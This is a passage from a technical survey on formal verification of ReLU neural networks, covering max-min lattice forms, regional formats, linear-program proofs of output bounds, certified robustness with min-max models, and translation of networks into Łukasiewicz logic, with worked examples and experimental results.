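where the gᵢ are its linear pieces and each Sⱼ is a set of pieces. J. M. Tarela and M. V. Martínez worked on such forms in the 1990s, and Ovchinnikov (2000), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, gave a short proof. He cuts the domain along every line or plane where two pieces are equal. Within each of the resulting cells the pieces never change order. For each cell, he takes the minimum of all pieces that are on or above f there. This minimum equals f inside its own cell, so the maximum over all cells is at least f everywhere. It remains to show that no cell's minimum exceeds f in some other cell.

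For a point b in the cell and a point a in another cell, it is enough to find a piece that is at or below f at a and at or above f at b. Since the order of the pieces is fixed within a cell, this piece is at or above f throughout b's cell. It is therefore included in that cell's minimum, so the minimum is at most f at a. Ovchinnikov finds the piece by moving from cell to neighbouring cell. An argument along a straight line, similar to one in Preto and Finger (2022), *Efficient representation of piecewise linear functions into Łukasiewicz logic modulo satisfiability*, is easier to picture. It compares f along the line from a to b with the chord, the straight line joining the values of f at a and b. If f starts out along or above the chord, the piece it follows at a is suitable, because that piece equals f at a and is at or above the chord at b. If f starts out below the chord, it must return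 to the chord by b. The piece it follows just before it first returns is below the chord at a and at or above it at b, so that piece is suitable.

The line from a to b has to stay inside the domain, so the domain must be convex. Ovchinnikov shows the problem with a function on a non-convex domain that has only two pieces, x₂ and −x₂. The function equals x₂ in one part of the domain and −x₂ in another, for the same values of x₂. Any combination of maxima and minima of x₂ and −x₂ depends only on x₂, so it can't match the function in both parts. A network's full input range is normally a box, which is convex.

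Besides lattice forms, Koutschan, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity*, list two other exact forms, differences of two convex piecewise-linear functions and weighted sums of maxima. They prove that with n inputs, the weighted sums need maxima of at most n + 1 linear functions, and that some functions need that many. A difference of convex functions is close to a lattice form, since max aᵢ − max bⱼ equals the maximum over i of the minimum over j of aᵢ − bⱼ, though the functions aᵢ − bⱼ need not be pieces of the original function.

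### From neurons to regions

To build the lattice form, an engineer first needs the pieces. Preto and Finger compute them in *regional format*, a list of pairs that each consist of a region and the linear piece that the network follows there. The regions cover the whole input box and overlap only at their edges. Their algorithm handles networks like E, with inputs between 0 and 1, ReLUs in the hidden layers and an output clipped to the same range. It works through the layers in order:

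1. Start with the whole input box. Each input is trivially a linear function of the inputs.
2. In the next layer, choose "off" or "on" for every neuron. Each weighted sum z is a linear function of the network's inputs, because the earlier choices have fixed all the earlier neurons. Add z ≤ 0 to the list of inequalities for each neuron that is off, and z ≥ 0 for each one that is on.
3. Replace the output of each "off" neuron by 0 and of each "on" neuron by z, and go on to the next layer.
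4. At the output, choose between the three cases "below 0", "between 0 and 1" and "above 1". Record the accumulated inequalities as the region, and 0, the current linear function or 1 as its piece.
5. Repeat for every other combination of choices.

With N hidden neurons and one output, this gives 3 × 2ᴺ combinations, most of which describe no input. Preto and Finger avoid many of them with linear programs. After each layer, a linear program checks whether any input satisfies the inequalities so far. If none does, the algorithm skips every combination that begins with these choices. Two more linear programs per neuron find the largest and smallest values of z over the input box, so that stable neurons get only one choice.

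Network E has two hidden neurons and therefore 12 combinations. Seven are impossible, including all three in which the first neuron is on and the second off. One describes only the corner (0, 0), where x₁ − x₂ + 1 just reaches the upper limit of 1. Preto and Finger count this case as empty, but a program that only tests whether the inequalities have a solution would keep it. Four regions remain:

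| Region | Inputs | Linear piece | Pieces on or above it throughout the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1 |
| B | (4/3)x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1/2 | x₁ − x₂ + 1 | x₁ − x₂ + 1 and 1 |
| C | (7/6)x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ (4/3)x₁ | (7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 | (7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and 1 |
| D | x₂ ≤ (7/6)x₁ | 1 | 1 and (7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 |

### From regions to the lattice form

Preto and Finger use the regions directly and don't cut the domain into Ovchinnikov's smaller cells. Write Ωⱼ for region j and pⱼ for its piece. For each region, they take the minimum of pⱼ and all other pieces that lie on or above it throughout Ωⱼ. The lattice form is the maximum of these minimums:

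f(x) = max over j of min { pₖ(x) : pₖ ≥ pⱼ on all of Ωⱼ }

To test whether pₖ is on or above pⱼ in a region, a linear program minimises pₖ − pⱼ there and checks that the result is not negative. For E, the last column of the table contains the four minimums. Regions C and D have the same one, and min(1/2, 1) is 1/2, so

E(x) = max( 1/2, min(1, x₁ − x₂ + 1), min(1, (7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) )

At the input (1/8, 1/2), the three terms are 1/2, 5/8 and 7/24. The largest is 5/8, which matches the result computed from the neurons.

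Ovchinnikov's proof doesn't apply here because regions can be larger than his cells, and two pieces may change order inside a region. The formula is correct if the list has the *lattice property*, meaning that for any two different regions i and j, there is a piece pₖ with pₖ ≤ pᵢ on all of Ωᵢ and pₖ ≥ pⱼ on all of Ωⱼ. This pₖ then belongs to the minimum for region j and keeps that minimum from exceeding the network's output in region i. Often pₖ is pᵢ or pⱼ, but not always. For i = A and j = D in network E, neither 1/2 nor 1 works, but the piece of region C does, because it is below 1/2 throughout A and at least 1 throughout D. Network E has the lattice property, since all 12 ordered pairs of regions satisfy the condition.

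### When the formula fails

In an earlier version of their 2022 paper, Preto and Finger followed most of the literature in assuming that every regional format has the lattice property. They then found a counterexample with five regions, in which two pieces cross along a line that runs through the interior of both their regions. The following function on the square from −1 to 1 has the same defect:

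| Region | Corners | Linear piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Top | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (1, 1) | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
| Right | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1/3) | x₂ |
| Sliver | (0, 0), (1, −1/3), (1, −2/5) | −x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Bottom | (0, 0), (1, −2/5), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | (x₂ − x₁)/7 |

Neighbouring pieces agree along their shared edges, so the function is continuous. Only 0 and (x₂ − x₁)/7 are nonnegative throughout the left region, so the formula uses min(0, (x₂ − x₁)/7) for that region. At (1, −1/3), this minimum is −4/21, or about −0.19, which is higher than the function's true value of −1/3. The pieces x₂ and −x₁ − 2x₂ could have lowered the minimum, but they are excluded because x₂ is negative in the lower half of the left region and −x₁ − 2x₂ is negative near its top corner.

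Cutting the left region along x₂ = 0, where its piece crosses the right region's piece, solves the problem. The function x₂ is at least 0 throughout the upper half, and the function −x₁ − 2x₂ is at least 0 throughout the lower half. Both functions equal −1/3 at the point in question, so neither half's minimum is too high there anymore. With six regions, the list has the lattice property.

Repeated cuts of this kind always succeed eventually. Preto and Finger prove that the property holds once the regions are small enough that all pieces keep a fixed order within each one, as in Ovchinnikov's cells. With m different pieces, this can take up to m! regions, so it makes sense to cut only where a pair fails.

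A faulty lattice form can give values that are too high but never too low, because each region's minimum equals f inside that region. If a verifier uses this form to prove that the output stays below some limit, the proof also holds for the network. However, the fault can cause false alarms, and it can invalidate a proof that the output stays above a limit.

### Proving an upper limit

The property from the previous section was that if x₂ − x₁ is at least 1/4, the output of E is at most 3/4. A maximum is at most 3/4 exactly when each of its terms is, so each term can be checked separately. A term is a minimum of linear functions, and a linear program finds its largest value with one extra variable t:

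maximise t, subject to t ≤ pₖ(x) for every piece pₖ in the term, and x in the input set

The results for E are as follows:

| Term | Largest value when x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1/4 | Reached at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | every input |
| min(1, x₁ − x₂ + 1) | 3/4 | (0, 1/4) |
| min(1, (7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) | 3/4 | (3/4, 1) |

All three values are at most 3/4, so the property holds. The proof uses no binary variables and no bounds on neurons. It is also easy to check by hand, because a solved linear program comes with multipliers that prove its result. For the last term they are 7/3 and 1/3:

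3/4 − ((7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) = (7/3)(x₂ − x₁ − 1/4) + (1/3)(1 − x₂)

Both brackets on the right are nonnegative for the permitted inputs, so the piece can't exceed 3/4. If a term did exceed the limit, the linear program would return an input where it does, and if the lattice form is correct, that input is a counterexample.

### Why a lower limit needs the dual form

This method doesn't work for a requirement that the output be at least some value c. A maximum is at least c at an input if any one of its terms is, and it can be a different term at each input. For example, |x| = max(x, −x) is never negative, but checking its terms one by one would fail to prove this, because each term is negative for half of the inputs.

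Exchanging the two operations solves this. In a *min-max form*, the function is a minimum of terms, each of which is a maximum of linear functions. The minimum is at least c exactly when every term is at least c. The smallest value of each term can again be found with a linear program, which minimises t subject to t ≥ pₖ(x) for every linear function pₖ in the term. For |x|, the only term is max(x, −x), and its smallest value is 0.

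The min-max form comes from the same table of comparisons. For each region, take the maximum of all pieces that are on or *below* pⱼ throughout Ωⱼ, and then take the minimum over the regions. The lattice property guarantees this formula too, because exchanging i and j in the property gives exactly the condition it needs. For E, regions A, B and C all give the same maximum and region D gives 1, so

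E(x) = min( 1, max(1/2, x₁ − x₂ + 1, (7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) )

With this form, two linear programs prove that the output is at least 3/4 whenever x₂ − x₁ is at most 1/4. One term is the constant 1, and the other has a minimum of 3/4 under this condition. Expanding the max-min form like a product of brackets also gives the min-max form, but this may enormously increase the number of terms.

The ACAS Xu properties include both upper and lower limits. Property 1 puts an upper limit on the clear-of-conflict score, y₀. Property 3 requires at least one other score to be lower than y₀, so the largest of the differences y₀ − y₁ to y₀ − y₄ must be positive. This is a lower limit on a piecewise-linear function of the inputs, so it needs a min-max form.

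### How many regions a network has

The linear programs for a finished lattice form are quick, but building the form may not be. Preto and Finger generated 1,100 networks with random weights and one output, and counted the non-empty regions. In some experiments they added layers of a fixed width, and in others they widened a fixed number of layers. The largest counts they report are:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per hidden layer | Inputs | Most regions in any such network |
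| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1,852 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 228 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 446 |

The networks in the top two rows have 50 hidden neurons each, which allow about 3.4 quadrillion combinations of choices. Discarding empty regions therefore removes almost everything. Even so, Preto and Finger conclude that the approach will have trouble with real networks, which are often larger than these. (A later section covers the theoretical limits on the number of regions.)

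On average, the number of regions rose smoothly with extra layers and steeply with extra width. Preto and Finger attribute the difference to the shape of the network. However, they always used as many inputs as neurons per layer, so the wider networks also had more inputs. A space with more dimensions can contain more regions, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of width. The maximums are also noisy, since there were only 25 networks of each of these shapes. This may be why the largest count for seven layers is higher than for ten.

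Only one of the 1,100 networks lacked the lattice property. It had five hidden layers of five neurons and 91 regions, and 36 of its 8,190 ordered pairs of regions failed the test. This is encouraging, but the networks were small and random, and trained networks might have crossing pieces more or less often. One failing pair is enough to make the formula unreliable, so an engineer should test every list. The test adds little work because computing the formula requires the same comparisons.

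These comparisons alone require a lot of computation. In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) give the number as m² linear programs for m regions, which is about 3.4 million for the network with 1,852 regions. For a single query, an engineer who already has the regions can skip this step. One linear program per region finds the largest or smallest value of its piece over the part of the region that the query covers. This takes at most 1,852 linear programs, works for both upper and lower limits, and doesn't depend on the lattice property. The lattice form is more useful if it will be translated into logic, if many regions share the same terms, or if the designer trains the model in lattice form from the start.

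### Certifying robustness with min-max forms

In *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023) trained models in min-max form. The output of their function g is safe when it is at least 0, so they look for the smallest value of g over a convex set X of possible inputs. Because they need a lower limit, they write g as the minimum of m terms gᵢ, each of which is a maximum of linear functions. They note that every ReLU network can be written this way.

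Since g is not convex, standard convex optimisation can't minimise it directly. Anderson and colleagues replace the single input x with a probability distribution over X and minimise the average of g. This doesn't change the answer, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value. They then show that a distribution with at most m points is enough. The resulting convex problem is to choose a point in X for each term, and weights that add up to 1, to minimise the weighted average of the terms at their points. The minimum is exact, and any point with a positive weight in the solution is a worst-case input. The proof requires X to be bounded and the dual problem, a companion maximisation with the same optimal value, to meet a technical condition, the existence of a Slater point. One formulation of the dual also requires every linear function to be the largest in its term somewhere,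 which linear programs can check.

They describe the result as the first exact certificate in polynomial time for general ReLU networks and their alternative representations. The time is polynomial in the size of the min-max form, which can be far larger than the original network. The efficiency comes mainly from this form. The smallest value of a minimum is the smallest of the terms' own minimums, so solving m separate convex problems, one for each term, would give the same answer. If X is a polytope, these are the linear programs used above for E. The construction with distributions combines them into a single problem.

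Their driving example is a simulated intersection where one car travels east at constant speed and the controlled car travels north. The controller sets the northbound car's acceleration from the positions and speeds of both cars. It is a minimum of ten terms with ten linear functions each, trained to imitate 500 runs of a hand-written controller. Anderson and colleagues proved that it always brakes while its own car is approaching the intersection and the other car is approaching or inside it. The proof covers a four-dimensional box of positions and speeds and assumes that the controller receives their exact values. It does not show that the car brakes hard enough to stop before the intersection.

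In their other experiment, they certify local robustness around images of handwritten 3s, which a model has to distinguish from 8s. Each check of a min-max model with 15 terms of 15 linear functions took 0.48 seconds on average. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons and checked it with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that splits a query into cases. This took 3.67 seconds. They also certified the min-max model for larger pixel changes than the ReLU network.

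The comparison involves two different models as well as two verifiers. Anderson and colleagues matched the models for accuracy on unaltered images, but trained the min-max model against pixel changes of up to 0.05 and the ReLU network against changes of up to 0.3. They also didn't convert the ReLU network into min-max form. The experiment therefore shows that a designer who can choose the model can get one that is quick to verify. It doesn't help an engineer verify an existing network, and Anderson and colleagues leave efficient conversion to future work.

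### Readability against size

Preto and Finger present the regional format as a way to make networks easier to interpret, and it does this for E. The lattice form makes it easy to see that the output stays between 1/2 and 1 and never rises when x₂ increases, neither of which is obvious from the weights.

This advantage disappears quickly as networks grow. The network with 1,852 regions has 561 weights and biases, but its pieces have 11 coefficients each, or up to 20,372 in total, not counting the inequalities that define the regions. Such a list is too long to read, although an engineer could still look up the region that contains a particular input and inspect its piece. For a collision-avoidance network, this would show how the scores depend on distance and angle in that situation.

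The list of linear pieces can be shorter if it only has to approximate the network. In *Logical Approximation and Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Lobo, Finger and Preto sampled 250 points from a small two-input network and fitted linear pieces to them. They obtained three pieces, plus four triangles to close the gaps between them, and these seven regions had the lattice property. The result depended heavily on the order in which the algorithm received the points. They sorted the points by x₁ − x₂ because they already knew the shape of the function. Sorting by x₁ produced so many pieces that verification became infeasible. Closing the gaps also gets harder with more inputs, since dividing a seven-dimensional cube into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalent of triangles, takes at least 1,175 of them.

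A proof about an approximation applies to the network only if the approximation error has a known bound. Fitting to sampled points doesn't provide one because, like testing, it checks only some of the possible inputs. Preto and Finger (2026) represent the network's function exactly by translating it into logical formulas neuron by neuron. This avoids listing the linear regions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

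## Translating the network into Łukasiewicz logic

The translation uses formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which the truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1. The logic's connectives are piecewise linear, so its formulas, like ReLU networks, compute piecewise-linear functions. An engineer can write both the network and the property as formulas, then check the property with a solver for this logic.

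### Connectives as piecewise-linear functions

A formula consists of variables joined by connectives. A *valuation* gives each variable a truth value, and the connectives then determine the value of the formula. Negation and strong disjunction are basic, and the other connectives are abbreviations. If A and B have the values a and b, the connectives give the following results:

| Connective | Definition | Truth value |
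| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | ¬A | 1 − a |
| Strong disjunction | A ⊕ B | min(1, a + b) |
| Strong conjunction | A ⊙ B = ¬(¬A ⊕ ¬B) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| Implication | A → B = ¬A ⊕ B | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| Maximum | A ∨ B = ¬(¬A ⊕ B) ⊕ B | max(a, b) |
| Minimum | A ∧ B = ¬(¬A ∨ ¬B) | min(a, b) |
| Equivalence | A ↔ B = (A → B) ∧ (B → A) | 1 minus the distance between a and b |

With only the values 0 and 1, this is ordinary true-or-false logic. A formula *holds* under a valuation if its value is 1, and it is *satisfiable* if it holds under at least one valuation. The implication A → B holds exactly when a ≤ b, and the equivalence A ↔ B exactly when a = b, so formulas can express inequalities and equations between truth values. They can also express subtraction, because A ⊙ ¬B has the value max(0, a − b), which is a ReLU applied to a − b.

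Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 whose linear pieces have integer coefficients. For example, *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) derives the formula (X ⊕ X) ⊙ ¬(X ⊙ X) for a function that rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falls to 0.

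The restriction to integers excludes most trained networks, and also E. If every variable is 0 or 1, every connective returns 0 or 1, and so does the whole formula. But E outputs 1/2 for the input (0, 1), so no formula in the variables X₁ and X₂ can represent it.

### How side conditions produce fractions

Logicians have extended the language in several ways to express fractions. Rational Łukasiewicz logic adds operators that divide a truth value by a whole number. Rational Pavelka logic adds a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen prove in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* that this second logic is as expressive as ReLU networks with rational weights, provided the neurons' values are scaled to fit between 0 and 1.

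Preto and Finger keep the plain logic because it already has tested solvers. They pair a formula φ with a set Φ of side conditions, and consider only valuations under which all the side conditions hold. They call this *representation modulo satisfiability*. The following side condition forces a variable Z to equal 1/b:

Z ↔ ¬(b − 1)Z

Here (b − 1)Z stands for b − 1 copies of Z joined by ⊕. The condition holds when the value z of Z equals 1 − min(1, (b − 1)z). The minimum cannot be 1, because z would then be 0, which would make the minimum 0. It must therefore be (b − 1)z, which gives z = 1/b. For b = 2 the condition is Z ↔ ¬Z, which is a contradiction in classical logic but holds here at z = 1/2.

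To represent x/3, Preto and Finger use a new variable W and three side conditions, where Z₃ is the constant 1/3:

Z₃ ↔ ¬(Z₃ ⊕ Z₃)

W ⊕ W ⊕ W ↔ X

W → Z₃

The second condition makes W a third of X when x is below 1. But at x = 1, any W from 1/3 upwards would satisfy it, because ⊕ caps the sum at 1. The third condition rules out values of W above 1/3.

In a correct representation, every network input must be compatible with the side conditions, and every valuation that satisfies those conditions must give φ the network's output for the valuation's inputs. The first requirement matters for soundness, for the same reason that the bounds in the mixed-integer encoding must be correct.

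Writing out a large multiple such as 1,000Z in full takes 1,000 copies of Z. Preto and Finger instead introduce variables for Z, 2Z, 4Z and so on, defining each as the previous one joined to itself by ⊕, and then combine the ones that make up 1,000 in binary. This takes ten new variables, and each doubling of the multiple adds one more.

### Three routes from network to formulas

The oldest of the three translations uses the lattice form. It represents each linear piece, clipped to [0, 1], by a formula with side conditions, and combines the formulas with ∧ and ∨. Combining them takes polynomial time in the size of the list of regions, but the list can be exponentially long. The formulas are wrong if the list lacks the lattice property.

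The second translation follows the network's architecture. Zhang and Bölcskei replace each ReLU by several neurons that are clipped like E's output. If clip(z) stands for max(0, min(1, z)) and M is the largest value that z can reach, then

max(0, z) = clip(z) + clip(z − 1) + ... + clip(z − ⌊M⌋)

where ⌊M⌋ is M rounded down. The first term covers the part of z between 0 and 1, the second the part between 1 and 2, and so on. In network E, the sums in the hidden neurons reach at most 4/3 and 3/2, so each neuron becomes two clipped ones.

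For a clipped neuron with integer weights, Zhang and Bölcskei obtain a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time. If f is the weighted sum and x₁ has the largest weight, a positive one, the rule is

clip(f) = (clip(f − x₁) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ clip(f − x₁ + 1)

Each step leaves two smaller problems, so the formula can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute weights. For rational weights, the translation first multiplies by a common denominator and later divides with the operators of rational Łukasiewicz logic. Finally, it substitutes the formulas of each layer into those of the next.

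Substitution makes formulas long because it copies a neuron's formula wherever the neuron's output appears. For example, the formula (X ⊕ X) ⊙ ¬(X ⊙ X) contains X four times. Composing s copies of this function produces a zigzag with 2ˢ linear pieces, and the resulting formula contains X 4ˢ times, which is more than a million for s = 10. If a network with a single hidden layer computes the same zigzag instead, the length of the extracted formula grows doubly exponentially with s.

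Preto and Finger avoid the copying when they adapt this translation to side conditions. They give each neuron's output a new variable, link it to the neuron's formula with ↔, and use only that variable in the next layer. Ten short formulas are then enough for the ten-copy zigzag.

But the number of clipped neurons can still grow exponentially with depth. If each layer has ten neurons, every weight is 1 and every bias is 0, a neuron in the first hidden layer can reach 10 and becomes about ten clipped neurons. A neuron in the second layer then has about a hundred inputs and becomes about a hundred clipped neurons. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten.

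Preto and Finger's new construction, the third translation, keeps one neuron for each original neuron. It replaces max(0, z) by

t = clip(z/M)

and multiplies the weights on this neuron's output in the next layer by M, which cancels the division. In the example with ten neurons per layer, M is 10 in the first hidden layer, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Each layer adds only a digit to a number, where the second translation multiplies the neurons by ten. Preto and Finger prove that both the running time and the total length of the formulas are polynomial in the size of the network.

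The construction computes M, an upper bound on the neuron's value, by adding the positive weights to the bias, as in interval arithmetic with inputs between 0 and 1. In deeper layers M can be larger than any value the neuron reaches, but the result is still exact because the construction divides by M and then multiplies by it again. If M were too small, it would clip values the neuron does reach and change the function.

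| Translation | Intermediate step | What can grow exponentially | Intermediate size for E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice form | List of regions and pieces | Number of regions | 4 regions |
| Several clipped neurons per ReLU | Larger network | Number of neurons | 4 hidden neurons |
| One rescaled neuron per ReLU | Network of the same size | Nothing | 2 hidden neurons |

### Network E as a set of formulas

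Dividing E's two hidden neurons by their maximums, M₁ = 4/3 and M₂ = 3/2, gives

t₁ = clip(x₁ − (3/4)x₂)

t₂ = clip((2/3)x₁ − (2/3)x₂ + 1/3)

and the output becomes

y = clip((4/3)t₁ + (3/2)t₂ + 1/2)

For the input (1/8, 1/2), t₁ is 0 and t₂ is 1/12, so the output is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, as before.

The general algorithm produces longer formulas than necessary for such a small network. By hand, E can be written as follows, with Z₂, Z₃ and Z₄ for the constants 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4:

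| Quantity | Side conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Constants | Z₂ ↔ ¬Z₂, Z₃ ↔ ¬2Z₃, Z₄ ↔ ¬3Z₄ |
| Q = x₂/4 | 4Q ↔ X₂, Q → Z₄ |
| R₁ = x₁/3 | 3R₁ ↔ X₁, R₁ → Z₃ |
| R₂ = x₂/3 | 3R₂ ↔ X₂, R₂ → Z₃ |
| First hidden neuron | T₁ ↔ X₁ ⊙ ¬3Q |
| Second hidden neuron | T₂ ↔ (2R₁ ⊕ Z₃) ⊙ ¬2R₂ |
| S = t₁/3 | 3S ↔ T₁, S → Z₃ |
| U = t₂/2 | 2U ↔ T₂, U → Z₂ |
| Output | Y ↔ 4S ⊕ 3U ⊕ Z₂ |

The connectives perform all the clipping. In the first hidden neuron, ⊙ with a negation computes max(0, x₁ − 3x₂/4), and ⊕ caps the sum at 1 in the output.

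### Time and formula size in the experiments

Preto and Finger implemented all three translations and ran them on random networks with five hidden layers and one output. Each network had the same number of inputs as neurons per hidden layer, ranging from one to seven, and they tested 100 networks of each size. The translation that follows the architecture with several clipped neurons per ReLU was much faster than the one that goes through the lattice form, but it produced larger formulas. The new construction was faster than the version with several clipped neurons and produced smaller formulas. Its advantage became clearer in a second test with up to 20 neurons per layer, where the number of clipped neurons in the older method rose sharply.

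Three of the 700 networks in the first test lacked the lattice property, and all three had seven neurons per layer. In one of them, 387 of the 156² ordered pairs of regions failed to satisfy the property. The lattice translation does not detect such failures without a separate test, which can require solving up to 2m³ linear programs for m regions. The other two translations don't depend on this property.

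Preto and Finger tested only the new construction on larger networks. It took less than five seconds on average to write the formulas for networks with ten hidden layers of 50 neurons. Larger whole-number parts in the weights affected neither the running time nor the size of the formulas. The experiments did not include solving any verification query with the formulas.

The implementation is also less exact than the theorem. It rescales the weights in floating-point arithmetic and approximates them by fractions with limited numerators and denominators. The resulting formulas represent a network with slightly different weights, so applying a proof about them to the original network requires a bound on the approximation error. Exact arithmetic would avoid the problem, since every floating-point weight is a fraction, but the numbers in the formulas would be longer.

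### Properties as satisfiability and consequence

Two kinds of question cover the properties in this work. *Reachability* asks whether some input makes the output at least a/b. This is the case exactly when the side conditions for the network and for the constant Z = 1/b can hold together with

aZ → φ

so it is a satisfiability question. If the formulas cannot all hold, the output is below a/b for every input.

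A requirement with a condition becomes a question about *logical consequence*, namely whether a conclusion holds under every valuation that satisfies a set of premises. The property of E from the earlier sections was that if x₂ − x₁ is at least 1/4, then y is at most 3/4. The premises are the side conditions in the table for E and

Z₄ → (X₂ ⊙ ¬X₁)

and the conclusion is Y → 3Z₄. Since the property is true, the conclusion follows from the premises.

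Because ⊕ clips sums at 1, it is easy to write the premise incorrectly. The condition is the same as x₁ + 1/4 ≤ x₂, but the formula (X₁ ⊕ Z₄) → X₂ does not encode it correctly. For the input (9/10, 1), ⊕ clips 9/10 + 1/4 to 1, so the formula holds even though x₂ − x₁ is only 1/10. The output there is 1, and a solver could report this input as a counterexample to a true property.

Checking consequence also works differently than in true-or-false logic, where a solver can add the negated conclusion to the premises and look for a contradiction. In Łukasiewicz logic, the negated conclusion holds only if the conclusion has the value 0. But a value of 0.9 also refutes the consequence, so the solver has to check whether the conclusion can take any value below 1 when the premises hold.

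*Robustness* is a consequence question with two copies of the network. Preto (2021), in *Semantics modulo satisfiability with applications*, considers networks that answer yes if the output is at least 1/2 and no otherwise. Such a network is robust for a threshold π and a limit ε if every input with an output of at least π still gives a yes after each coordinate changes by at most ε. The premises include a variable Pᵢ for the size of each change, the condition that Pᵢ is at most ε, and

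(X′ᵢ ↔ Xᵢ ⊕ Pᵢ) ∨ (X′ᵢ ↔ Xᵢ ⊙ ¬Pᵢ)

so that the changed input X′ᵢ is the original one plus or minus Pᵢ, kept between 0 and 1. Another premise states that the first copy's output is at least π, and the conclusion states that the second copy's output is at least 1/2.

This is a form of global robustness, but with π above 1/2 it leaves out inputs near the border between the two answers.

Preto uses binary search to find the highest reachable output. The first check is for an output of 1, the next for 1/2, and the third for 3/4 or 1/4, depending on the previous answer. The same method finds the largest ε for which a network is robust.

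### The Australian rain forecaster

Preto tested the method on a network that predicts whether it will rain in Australia the next day. Its four inputs are the day's rainfall, the humidity at 3 p.m., the air pressure at 9 a.m. and whether it rained that day. He trained it on about ten years of daily observations from several cities. It has one hidden layer of four ReLUs and a clipped output, interpreted as the probability of rain. The translation used 48 regions, one for each combination of neuron states and output case, and an exhaustive check confirmed the lattice property. Preto and Finger later presented the case study in a journal article, *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* (2023).

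The network's highest output was between 0.537 and 0.539, so it never gives rain a probability above about 54%.

Preto measured robustness in steps of 1/32 of each input's range. The network did not tolerate one step at a threshold of 1/2, but it tolerated one step at 0.52 and 0.53, and two at about 0.537. The last result covers very few inputs, because that threshold is within about 0.001 of the highest possible output. The queries also allow the answer to "did it rain today?" to be any number between 0 and 1, so they include inputs that can't occur. The proofs remain valid for real weather, but the highest possible output for real weather could be lower and the tolerance higher.

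Building the formulas took less than a second, but some robustness checks took up to two months on a shared machine with two processors. Preto attributes this to the lack of suitable techniques for deciding consequence in Łukasiewicz logic. The network itself is small enough to check quickly with linear programming. Its 48 regions give 48² = 2,304 ways to place the original and changed inputs, and for each, one linear program with eight variables can find the lowest output after the change. An ordinary computer could solve all 2,304 programs in seconds.

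In 2023, Preto, Manyà and Finger benchmarked existing Łukasiewicz solvers on neural-network properties, using formulas from the lattice translation. Preto and Finger propose similar tests with the new, shorter formulas.

### Compared with a mixed-integer encoding

Any property of these networks that can be proved through Łukasiewicz logic can also be expressed in a mixed-integer encoding, since every connective is piecewise linear. In the rain study, Preto's prover turned the formulas back into arithmetic, as constraints for the SMT solver Yices. The logic was therefore an extra layer in that case, because the same kind of solver could have been given the neurons' constraints directly.

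Łukasiewicz logic provides a common language for the network and the property. Conditions, alternatives and comparisons between several networks are all formulas, and an engineer can nest them without designing new binary variables for each case. The logic also has an established theory, including a proof that satisfiability is NP-complete, which places reachability in a known complexity class. A solver developed for the logic might exploit structure that is hard to see in a list of inequalities, but neither the rain study nor the 2026 experiments compared the logical approach with a mixed-integer verifier.

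Translation might also give a readable description of what a network has learned. Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas, built deep networks from them and ran their extraction method on the networks. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals. But these networks were built to have a compact logical structure, which a network trained on data may lack. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people can't necessarily interpret large formulas.

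No collision-avoidance network appears among the applications in Preto and Finger's July 2026 overview of their research, *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*. An ACAS Xu network would need some preparation, because its five scores are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. An engineer could shift and scale all five by the same amounts, using bounds on the output layer, which preserves their order. If Y₀ to Y₄ stand for the scaled scores and Y₀ for clear of conflict, a violation of property 3 is

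(Y₀ → Y₁) ∧ (Y₀ → Y₂) ∧ (Y₀ → Y₃) ∧ (Y₀ → Y₄)

together with the input bounds. With 300 ReLUs, the network is smaller than the largest ones that Preto and Finger translated in under five seconds. Whether a Łukasiewicz solver could then answer the query in a reasonable time is an open question.

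## How hard the check is in the worst case

A query about a ReLU network can encode any problem from a large family of logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so most computer scientists expect every exact verifier to be slow on some networks. The time needed depends heavily on the number of inputs and layers. Collision avoidance is one of the easier cases because it has only five inputs.

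### What NP-completeness means

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Trying every on-off pattern of n neurons takes longer than polynomial time, because there are 2ⁿ patterns and 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A question in NP is *NP-complete* if every other question in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every question in NP. Researchers have looked for one since the 1970s without success, and whether one exists is the open problem called "P versus NP".

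Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists in ReLU verification is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found and repaired flaws in the proofs of both membership in NP and NP-hardness.

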